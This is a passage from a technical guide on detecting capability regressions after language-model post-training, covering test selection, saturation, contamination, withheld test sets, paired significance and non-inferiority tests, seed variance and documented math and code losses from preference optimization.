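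Thede and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO with the same number of examples, mix of fields, learning rate and batch size. DPO lost about 2.7% on average, while SFT lost up to 12.7%. DPO's smaller losses were not simply due to learning less, since in the main runs it raised LegalBench scores by an average of 4.3% across the seven models, against 2.3% for SFT. SFT did better, though, on a test of cause and effect in medical texts. DPO still needs testing, because some models lost about 9% in other languages after it, and Llama models became 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests.

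The study suggests that developers can't predict which abilities will fall, though doing so could save them money. Larger models were not consistently less prone to losses. Replacing the legal data with general data from Tülu 3 reduced some losses and increased others. Changes in one capability were also only weakly correlated with changes in another, with a median absolute correlation of 0.21. A regression suite therefore needs a separate test for each important ability.

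### Listing capabilities by use and by risk

Developers should start with a sample of real requests, sort them by task, and include in the suite every task that makes up a meaningful share of use. They should then add abilities that people rarely use but whose failure would be serious. A coding assistant may rarely delete files, for example, but it has to do so correctly. CapTrack's three groups are a useful checklist for finding omissions.

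Every regression suite should test refusals. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports them at each stage of training. One of its tests, Do-Anything-Now, is a set of 300 attempts to talk a model into harmful answers. Between SFT and the final version of the 8B model, the average on five main skills rose from 64.9 to 68.8, while the share of Do-Anything-Now prompts the model refused fell from 88.3% to 62.0%.

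A refusal test also needs harmless requests, or a model could get full marks by refusing everything. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look unsafe, such as questions that use violent words figuratively. The same 8B model's XSTest score rose from 90.4% to 93.3%, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the loss.

### Choosing tests with room to fall and to rise

A test can show a change only if the score has room to move. OLMo 2 1B, a small pre-trained model in *OPEN-1B* (2026), scores 3.3% on GSM8K, so its score can barely fall. Tülu 3 70B scores 93.5% on the same test, which Lambert and colleagues describe as close to saturation. Developers should first run each candidate test on the current checkpoint and prefer tests with mid-range scores for their main measures.

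A test is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling and their differences are too small to measure. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Older tests and tests with fewer items were more likely to be saturated. Their index compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right],\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

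Here $n$ is the number of items, and $\alpha$ controls how much a larger test reduces the assumed error. When $S$ is near 1, the test can't distinguish the top models. Akhtar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 so that very large tests would not dominate, but the usual standard error has $\alpha$ at 1. Suppose a test has 400 items and the top scores run from 95% to 93%. The index is 0.93 (very high, in their bands) with $\alpha$ at 0.5, and 0.24 (low) with $\alpha$ at 1. Fewer than one in five of their benchmarks stayed in the same band when they made this change, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. Their claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends on the choice of $\alpha$, and a developer learns more from its own model's score.

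GSM8K and HumanEval (164 short Python problems) are too easy to be main measures for leading models. The final version of Tülu 3 405B already scored above 95% on both. MMLU and MATH-500 are also becoming too easy. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit both, though developers may have other reasons for leaving out a score.

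These older tests are still useful. Smaller models have not saturated them, and CapTrack found its math and code losses on a group of tests that includes GSM8K and HumanEval. They are also good for catching faults, because a score near the ceiling can still fall and has little noise. With 500 items, the standard error is 0.8 points at a score of 97% and 2.2 points at 50%. Ettinger and colleagues saw GSM8K drop from 49 to 0 when they added special chat-formatting tokens to data used before post-training. The models had begun to print those tokens in their answers, which broke the grading. An easy test reveals a fault like that immediately, but it won't show that a model has become worse at hard problems.

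Solutions to a saturated test may also contain information that the score leaves out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a judge model compare correct solutions from different models, then used the comparisons to predict how well each model would do on harder items. The predictions had about a fifth the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But in math they failed to beat that baseline in three historical periods, and judges calibrated on older models underrated the first reasoning models. Post-training also changes how a model writes its solutions, so using harder problems is safer than relying on this method.

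### Tests for particular abilities

Many developers test competition math with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each year's test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) averages 32 runs on AIME 2025 and 2026. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in each answer but does not add new kinds of problems.

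To test how well a model writes short programs, developers can use LiveCodeBench, which collects new problems from programming contests and labels them by date. They can choose problems published after the model's training data ends, which the model is unlikely to have seen. They need to check the dates each time, because version 6 covers February to May 2025 and a model trained in 2026 may well have seen its problems.

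*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a short formatting requirement to LiveCodeBench questions. Comparing scores with and without the requirement shows whether a model can still write correct code while following an instruction. Developers can make the same change to their own math and code tests with almost no extra work.

Fixing a fault in a large project is also different from writing a short function. SWE-bench tests models on real issues from public software repositories, and Terminal-Bench gives them tasks to complete in a command line. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect whether a model saw the repositories in training. A developer with private code should build some tasks from it.

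Tool use needs tests with several steps. In CapTrack, scores fell on MNMS, which requires a sequence of tools, but stayed fairly stable on the single-turn tests of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Long-context tests should likewise require more than finding one sentence in a long document. The questions in LongBench-V2, for example, require reasoning over the whole text.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Developers can measure this by asking the model for a confidence level on questions they already use. Calibration belongs in the suite because a model can become overconfident while its accuracy stays the same.

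### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers are in the training data. Contamination can hide a regression because a new checkpoint may recall answers to problems it can no longer solve. Developers should search each new batch of post-training data for test items, including items inside templates, because Ettinger and colleagues found whole test sets copied into templates in existing public datasets.

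Contamination does not always raise a score. Ettinger and colleagues trained matched models with and without the leaked items. The model trained without them scored considerably lower on DROP and SQuAD but higher on GSM8K, even though GSM8K had leaked completely. A team working on another model had seen the same thing and explained that the leaked text was in a different format from the test. Because the effect varies between tests, developers can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount for contamination. They have to remove the leaked items and retrain, or use a different test.

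### Why some tests must stay hidden from developers

Each time developers use a test score to choose data or settings, they fit the model a little more closely to that test, even if none of its questions enter the training data. Lambert and colleagues checked for this by splitting their tests into a development set, which guided their decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not examine until the models were finished. The table shows the change in scores, in points, from SFT to the final model.

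| Skill (development test, unseen test) | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH, DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Code (HumanEval, BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Instructions (IFEval, IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU, GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |

The 70B model gained nine points on the math test that guided development and almost nothing on the unseen one. Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent. They think the main reason was that the models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, even where the unseen test did not require it. Using LaTeX sometimes disrupted the models' reasoning and sometimes broke the program that extracts answers.

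On code, they write that later stages improved performance on harder unseen tests. That is true of the 70B model, but the 8B model's BigCodeBench score fell from 11.5% to 7.4%. The test had 148 problems, so the drop is about six problems and could be noise.

Instruction following provides the clearest evidence of overfitting. The final 8B model scored 82.4% on IFEval, which its developers could see, but only 24.3% on IFEval-OOD, an unseen test with the same structure and new kinds of constraints. This gap alone proves little, because the new constraints may just be harder. But Lambert and colleagues also trained a version without their persona data, synthetic examples written from the viewpoint of invented people. Removing them lowered the IFEval score from 72.8% to 53.6%, while the IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6% to 18.0%.

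The same institute kept this practice for its later open models. Ettinger and colleagues used RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, to develop Olmo 3 and withheld HELMET, a broader set, until the end. On texts of 65,000 tokens, the 32B model ranked fourth of five comparable models on RULER and third on HELMET, so there was no sign of overfitting to RULER. *OPEN-1B* reuses the division from OLMo 2, which withholds GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, among other tests. A withheld test can therefore be public, as long as the developers ignore it when they make decisions.

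A withheld test checks whether gains carry over to new problems. It works best if a separate team runs it only on release candidates, because developers who see the score every week will start to train for it. Lambert and colleagues had no unseen test for safety, a gap other developers should avoid. A withheld test can still become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of their 60 were private.

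### Reliability on easy items

Most benchmarks reward a model for solving hard problems some of the time, but users also need it to solve easy problems every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this reliability with 544 prompts for tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture, sorting a list or editing a string of letters. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

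Each model answered every prompt six times. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^{k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

pass^k is the chance that all $k$ answers are correct, whereas pass@k requires only one correct answer. A model that gets a prompt right five times out of six has an accuracy of 83% and a pass@4 of 100%, but a pass^4 of only 33%. For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 values of its four prompts, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

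The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Requiring all 16 answers to be correct reduced their average to 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

Part of this widening comes simply from requiring more correct answers in a row. A model with Astra's single-try accuracy of 97.8% would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time if its errors were independent. Astra did much better because most of its errors fell on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never solved and half from prompts that it solved only sometimes. Developers should report these separately, since losing an ability is a different problem from becoming unreliable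 at it.

The stricter score is also noisier. The 95% interval for Gemini 4 Carbon is ±1.7 points on single tries and ±6.4 points on families. A bigger gap between two checkpoints is therefore not always stronger evidence that they differ.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, so the results do not show how often models fail on everyday requests. People got 90.8% of the original versions right, so the prompts are not trivial for them. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the full score is a poor measure for a model that only handles text.

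Reasoning effort made a large difference on text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced it from high to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on math and symbol tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Two checkpoints need to run at the same effort setting, or a change in settings will look like a change in ability. One refusal also fails a whole family, and refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4.4 points.

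Kelly and colleagues published 112 prompts and withheld the other 432. The public prompts form only 28 families, so each family is worth 3.6 points. Developers who care about math and code should apply the same method to their own easy problems, by writing three variants of each and running them several times.

### A sample suite

How often to run each test depends on how much compute it takes and whether developers may see the result. Lambert and colleagues evaluated their 8B model every 100 steps of reinforcement learning and their 70B model every 40. Some 8B runs scored higher on GSM8K and IFEval than the released model but tended to do worse on other tests. Frequent checks on two or three easy tests help find breakdowns, but developers need the wider suite to choose a checkpoint.

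The suite below is for a general assistant that people use for math and code. Most item counts follow CapTrack's sample sizes. The numbers of private and unpublished tasks are suggestions, and a developer looking for small drops will need more.

| Capability | Test | Items | When to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic math and answer format | GSM8K sample | 500 | Every saved checkpoint |
| Exact instructions | IFEval | 541 | Every saved checkpoint |
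| Competition math | AIME 2025 and 2026, 32 runs | 60 | After each training stage |
| Short programs | Newest LiveCodeBench problems | About 270 | After each training stage |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro sample | 1,000 | After each training stage |
| Calibration | Stated confidence on the MMLU-Pro sample | Same 1,000 | After each training stage |
| Other languages | MGSM (school math in ten languages) | 500 | After each training stage |
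| Tool use | BFCL and MNMS | 1,362 | After each training stage |
| Refusals | XSTest and HarmBench (harmful requests) | 650 | After each training stage |
| Repository-level coding | Tasks from private repositories | 200 | Release candidates |
| Long context | LongBench-V2, up to 125,000 tokens | 305 | Release candidates |
| Reliability on easy items | Public part of Humanity's First Exam, six runs | 112 | Release candidates |
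| Withheld math and code | Unpublished problems held by a separate team | 300 of each | Release candidates |

Akhtar and colleagues advise test makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. Developers can likewise plan to replace a main measure once their own model passes, say, 90%. Before switching, they should run the old and new tests on the same checkpoint so that the change doesn't hide a regression.

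## Telling a real drop from noise

Two checkpoints can have the same accuracy even though the second newly fails 8% of the items and newly solves a different 8%. The change in accuracy is only the difference between these gains and losses, so developers should save the result for every item and count both.

Two models with equal scores often get different questions right. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a model and a compressed version that uses less memory. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those, some answers had flipped between right and wrong. On one MMLU subject with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right.

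### Flips and lucky guesses

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, call the share of items that flip to wrong "forgetting" ($F$) and the share that flip to right "backward transfer" ($BT$). If $a_i$ is 1 when the model answers item $i$ correctly and 0 when it does not, then over $N$ items

$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\{a_i^{pre}=1,\ a_i^{post}=0\},\qquad BT=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\{a_i^{pre}=0,\ a_i^{post}=1\}.$$

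On a multiple-choice test, some flips are only changes of luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. Random picks are wrong $k-1$ times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ has guessed correctly on a share $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of the items. Multiplying the lucky share before training by the share of wrong answers after it gives the flips to wrong expected by chance:

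$$C=\frac{(1-\bar a^{pre})(1-\bar a^{post})}{k-1}$$

The expected number of lucky flips to right is the same. The adjusted measures are therefore $F_{true}=\max(F-C,0)$ and $BT_{true}=\max(BT-C,0)$.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no item changes from wrong to right, so $F$ is 10%. Before training, the model got 20% of the items wrong, which implies lucky guesses on another 6.7%. Multiplying 6.7% by the 30% it gets wrong after training gives 2%, and subtracting that from $F$ leaves an adjusted forgetting of 8%. The paper gives "about 6%" for this example in both the preprint and the final version, but its formula gives 8%.

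The method also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, and its formula further assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely to turn wrong than any other item. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model will probably have to guess again on the same items. Suppose its knowledge doesn't change, its accuracy stays at 80%, and it guesses afresh each time. It doesn't know 26.7% of the answers. It guesses a quarter of those correctly the first time and gets three quarters of these lucky guesses wrong the second time, so 5% of all items flip to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so the remaining 3.7 points look like forgetting.

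Real models often repeat their guesses, which makes this problem smaller. Harmon and colleagues also compared their measure with a stricter one that counts only items with the same result in two runs of each checkpoint, and found the same overall trends. The trends are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### How much models forget

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. They ran each benchmark at least three times. Their main text gives the number of public benchmarks as 12, but their appendix lists 18 datasets. They call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that.

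The table shows three of the pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 Coder 14B Instruct had instruction tuning, and QwQ-32B had reasoning training. Each cell gives the percentage of items lost, then the percentage gained.

| Group | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 Coder 14B Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 / 3.9 | 16.6 / 2.8 | 15.7 / 2.9 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 / 10.8 | 14.3 / 10.2 | 13.2 / 9.0 |
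| Logic | 10.9 / 17.0 | 6.9 / 11.5 | 2.8 / 11.8 |
| Math, multiple choice | 7.3 / 19.3 | 6.2 / 17.5 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
| Math, written answers | 1.6 / 11.8 | 3.0 / 20.3 | 1.1 / 54.8 |
| Total | 10.8 / 11.4 | 8.9 / 8.6 | 5.4 / 10.3 |

The Qwen coder lost 8.9% and gained 8.6%, so its average hardly changed. But its culture score fell by about 14 points, and its written math score rose by about 17.

Most models trained from a base model showed low to moderate forgetting overall, with the worst losses in culture and knowledge and large gains in math and logic. Training an instruction-tuned model on a small reasoning dataset changed little except math. One such model, LIMO v1 32B, lost 2.6% of items overall and gained 32.6% on written math. Large datasets gave mixed results, and narrow ones caused the largest losses. A 7B Nemotron model trained to reason about code lost 17.7% and gained only 6.7%.

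These results count against the idea that post-training weakens every ability. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting than earlier academic work on sequential training had reported, and larger models tended to forget less. Most of the models gained at least as much as they lost. But a developer whose users ask about films and sport could still end up with a worse product.

The study's culture group contains only two tasks, on movie recommendations and sports. The base models were also given worked examples, while the tuned models were given instructions to reason step by step, so part of the math gain probably comes from better elicitation. Likewise, some of the forgetting may be a failure to show knowledge that the model still has. The study found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but its models also differ in size and data. Earlier experiments that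 found more forgetting under SFT are better evidence on this point because they compared the two methods directly.

### A paired test

Suppose a developer runs the old and new checkpoints on the same 1,000 items:

| | New checkpoint right | New checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint right | 730 | 70 |
| Old checkpoint wrong | 40 | 160 |

Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 77%. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 110 flips. If the checkpoints were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ flips to wrong and $c$ flips to right,

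$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{70-40}{\sqrt{110}}\approx2.86.$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about 0.4% of the time, so the drop is very likely real. An unpaired test, which uses only the two accuracies, misses it:

$$z=\frac{0.80-0.77}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.80\times0.20}{1000}+\dfrac{0.77\times0.23}{1000}}}\approx1.63$$

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96. Both checkpoints answered the same questions, but the unpaired test treats the scores as if they came from two different sets, one of which might have been easier.

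The paired standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.11-0.0009}{1000}}\approx0.0104,$$

so the 95% interval for the drop is about 1.0 to 5.0 points. The unpaired interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a drop of 6.6.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend an exact version of the test that tests only for drops and calculates the coin-toss probability directly. Here that probability is about 0.3%. The exact version is also safer when there are few flips.

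Kübler and colleagues tried the method on compressed models, using benchmarks with about 25,000 items. Running Llama 3.1 8B a second time flipped 1.3% of the items because of small rounding differences. Software or hardware changes that should have had no effect flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Two compressed versions each flipped about 9%, but one had a clear drop of 0.79 points and the other had none. A high flip count is therefore evidence of a regression only if more items flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

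Developers can test their procedure for detecting drops by comparing two samples from the same checkpoint, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If it often reports a drop between these samples, the procedure is faulty.

Because only flips matter, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing items that rarely flip. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This removed almost half the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed models. Filtering this way is riskier for post-training, which usually changes a model more than compression does, because it drops the questions the old checkpoint always gets right, where a serious loss would show.

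### No significant drop and no important drop

A significance test checks for any drop at all, while a non-inferiority test checks whether the drop is smaller than a margin that developers fixed in advance. A checkpoint passes the non-inferiority test only if the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below that margin. With a margin of 2 points, the checkpoint in the example fails because its drop could be as large as 5 points. The interval also includes drops below 2 points, so the data do not prove that the loss is too large, but passing requires evidence that it is small enough.

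If the developer had used only 200 items, with 14 flips to wrong and 8 to right, the drop would still be 3 points, but $z$ would be 1.28, so a report could truthfully state that there was no significant drop. The 95% interval would run from a gain of 1.6 points to a drop of 7.6. The smaller test would hide the problem, so a developer who treats "not significant" as a pass has an incentive to run small tests.

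A statistically significant difference can still be small. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the two languages for four models. None was larger than 4.8 points, which is within the study's margin of 10 points, though that margin would be much too wide for most regression tests.

Singh gives a formula for the number of items needed. With a flip rate $p_d$ and a margin $m$,

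$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2}.$$

This sample size gives 80% power for a one-sided non-inferiority test at the 5% level when the true drop is zero. Singh presents it as giving 80% power to show that two models are equivalent in both directions, but its power for that is about 60%. For a flip rate of 11% and a margin of 2 points, the test needs about 1,700 items. If the true drop is 1 point, only 1 point of the margin is left, and the test needs about 6,800.

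The number of test items needed depends more on the flip rate than on the difficulty of the test. At the flip rates typical of Singh's compressed models, a 2-point margin requires 749 items on GPQA and 2,164 on MMLU, although GPQA is harder. Post-training can cause more flips. The Qwen coder's gains and losses total 17.5% even after adjusting for guessing, so the same margin would require about 2,700 items.

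Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

### Small tests and repeated sampling

If a model answers each of the 30 problems in a year's AIME once before and once after post-training, the exact one-sided test can reach the 5% level only if at least five answers change from right to wrong, even when none change from wrong to right. An observed drop smaller than 16.7 points therefore cannot be statistically significant at that level.

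A model's score can also vary a lot between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15% between runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that results from one set of five runs can differ from the next, so five runs may not be enough either.

Repeated sampling removes only part of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging many answers removes the first but not the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that includes both. With $K$ answers per question from each model, the smallest difference that a two-sided test at the 5% level will detect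 80% of the time is

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' prediction variances. The data variance, $\omega^2$, measures how much the true gap between them varies from question to question. It is small if the same questions are hard for both models.

The next table applies the formula to a 30-problem test, assuming that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Each column uses a different correlation between the two checkpoints' success rates across problems. The figures are rough because the formula works best on larger tests.

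| Answers per problem | Detectable difference, correlation 0.5 | Detectable difference, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 30 points |
| 4 | 21 points | 16 points |
| 16 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 32 | 16 points | 8 points |
| 128 | 15 points | 7 points |
| Unlimited | 15 points | 7 points |

Beyond about 32 answers per problem, more sampling makes little difference, and only adding problems helps. Using two years of AIME (60 problems) with 32 answers each would lower the smallest detectable difference to between 6 and 11 points. The fall in Qwen3's AIME scores after post-training should be interpreted with these limits in mind.

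*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) recommends sampling at least 64 answers per problem, because AIME 2025 scores averaged over 16 answers per problem still varied by several points. This is good advice if the goal is only a precise score on those 30 problems.

Averaging helps most with closely related checkpoints. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that, on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from prediction noise was about six times that from data noise. Averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints raised $z$ from 1.7 to 3.5. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that a difference must be 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison of single runs, but only 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

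Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of prediction noise. At temperature zero, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question may always be right, and one that was right 40% of the time may always be wrong. The randomness then becomes data noise, which averaging repeated answers cannot remove.

Miller suggests that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example uses an $\omega^2$ of 1/9, but its assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. However, the example also assumes no prediction noise. With one sampled answer per question and the spread of success rates used in the table, the test would need about 3,600 questions.

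### Items that belong together

The calculations so far treat items as independent, but many tests contain groups of related items. DROP has several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same problems in ten languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that accounting for these groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP and 1.88 times as large on MGSM.

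Let $d_{ic}$ be the change in score on item $i$ in group $c$, and let $\bar d$ be the average change. The paired standard error for grouped items is

$$SE=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_{i\in c}(d_{ic}-\bar d)\right)^2}.$$

Changes in the same direction within a group add up before they are squared, which makes the standard error larger. Suppose the 1,000 items in the paired example were 250 problems with four versions each, and the four versions always flipped together. The standard error would double, $z$ would fall to 1.43, and the drop would no longer be significant.

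Repeated answers to one problem also form a group, so developers should average them first, as they would several raters' votes on one prompt. Thirty AIME problems with 32 answers each then count as 30 items, not 960.

### Differences between training runs

A paired test can show that one checkpoint is worse than another, but not that the training method caused the drop. The same method would produce a slightly different model with another random seed, which controls things like the order of the training data. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this training seed from an evaluation seed, which affects only the answers sampled from a finished checkpoint. Rerunning an evaluation therefore does not measure variation between training runs.

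Variation between training runs that differ only in random seed can be larger than the effects developers are looking for. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one SFT recipe with new seeds and scored the results on a 1,000-item benchmark. The variation between runs was about twice the 3.4-point margin of error from sampling the questions. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), standard deviations on GSM8K over three seeds ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points for 1.5B models, depending on the training method. Two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

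An overall score can hide variation between training seeds. *CaveBench* (2026) trained a model twice with KTO, a preference optimization method, changing only the seed. On the same 200 questions, all of one length, the two models scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a gap of 6.5 points. Their overall scores were 47.8% and 50.3%, a gap of 2.5 points.

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1.8 points. The difference between two recipes with one run each then has a standard deviation of $1.8\sqrt2\approx2.5$ points, so a 3-point drop could easily be luck. Averaging three runs of each recipe would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.5 points. The paired test is enough for deciding whether to ship a particular checkpoint, since users will get that checkpoint whatever caused the drop. But developers need several training runs before they attribute the drop to the recipe or change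 the recipe because of it. If these cost too much, repeating the recipe on a smaller model gives a rough estimate of the variation.

### Many tests at once

A regression suite with 20 tests gives noise 20 chances to look like a drop. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%.$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. The drop from 80% to 77%, with an exact probability of about 0.3%, would just miss that threshold. Holm's method gives the same protection but is a little less strict. It compares the smallest probability with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first probability above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles paired comparisons, grouped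 items and corrections for multiple tests.

A stricter threshold also misses more real drops. For a regression suite, it is often better to treat an uncorrected result as a warning and repeat that test on new items, because rerunning the old items would only remove prediction noise.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results from a suite of benchmarks into one decision. The pooled test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks, which works best if the model got slightly worse at everything. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant drop and simulates how often chance would produce one as significant somewhere in the suite. Fisher's method combines the probabilities from the separate tests and falls between the two. For one compressed Llama model, the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance was 21% under the pooled test and 1.4% under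 the max-drop test. Post-training losses tend to be concentrated in a few abilities, so the max-drop test is the better choice for them. A developer who raises an alarm if any of the three methods gives a probability below 5% could have a false alarm rate of up to 15%.

If a checkpoint has to pass every non-inferiority test, no correction for multiple testing is necessary, because extra tests only make it harder for a bad model to pass. But they also make it harder for a good one. With 20 independent tests that each have 80% power, a checkpoint with no losses would pass them all only $0.8^{20}\approx1\%$ of the time. Raising the power of each test to 99% increases this to 82%, but requires about two and a half times as many items at the same margin. Developers who don't have enough items should set strict margins for only a few important abilities and use the other tests as warnings.

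## Documented losses in math and code after post-training

Researchers have documented losses in math and code after four kinds of post-training: preference optimization, general training that follows reasoning training, safety training, and tool-use training. In nearly every case, the metric the training targeted went up. The losses range from a couple of points to more than 40. Some of the largest probably come from a change in how the model answers that leaves much of its underlying ability intact.

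### Preference optimization

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared nine preference optimization methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models are now old and small, but the study is still useful because every method took the same chat and math tests. Their own method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO. DPO scores a response by how much more likely it is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy. SimPO drops the reference copy and uses the average log-probability of the response's tokens.

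They tested each method in four setups. In the two "Base" setups, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a public set of conversations, then ran each method on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. The two "Instruct" setups started from the chat models released by Mistral and Meta. Each of these models wrote five responses to every prompt, and a separate ranking model chose the best and worst as a training pair.

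Each cell gives the GSM8K score, then the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 / 8.4 | 40.5 / 17.1 | 46.3 / 6.2 | 68.7 / 26.0 |
| RRHF | 4.8 / 11.6 | 37.8 / 25.3 | 44.3 / 12.1 | 66.1 / 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 / 10.9 | 39.7 / 24.1 | 48.8 / 12.3 | 66.6 / 26.9 |
| DPO | 21.8 / 15.1 | 40.3 / 26.8 | 38.7 / 18.2 | 49.8 / 40.3 |
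| IPO | 27.1 / 11.8 | 39.4 / 20.3 | 22.7 / 14.4 | 58.2 / 35.6 |
| CPO | 33.1 / 9.8 | 38.7 / 23.8 | 46.9 / 10.8 | 67.4 / 28.9 |
| KTO | 38.5 / 13.1 | 38.8 / 24.5 | 39.0 / 14.2 | 57.0 / 33.1 |
| ORPO | 42.2 / 14.7 | 36.9 / 24.5 | 50.0 / 12.2 | 64.6 / 28.5 |
| R-DPO | 18.1 / 17.4 | 37.0 / 27.3 | 39.3 / 17.6 | 43.9 / 41.1 |
| SimPO | 22.2 / 21.5 | 35.3 / 32.1 | 31.5 / 22.0 | 50.7 / 44.7 |

The win rate rose in all 36 cases, and the GSM8K score fell in 29 of them. On Llama 3 Instruct, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 14 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 19. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of the difference between two of these scores is less than two points. On Mistral Instruct, only SimPO's drop is statistically significant in an unpaired test, while most of the Llama losses are far above the threshold for significance.

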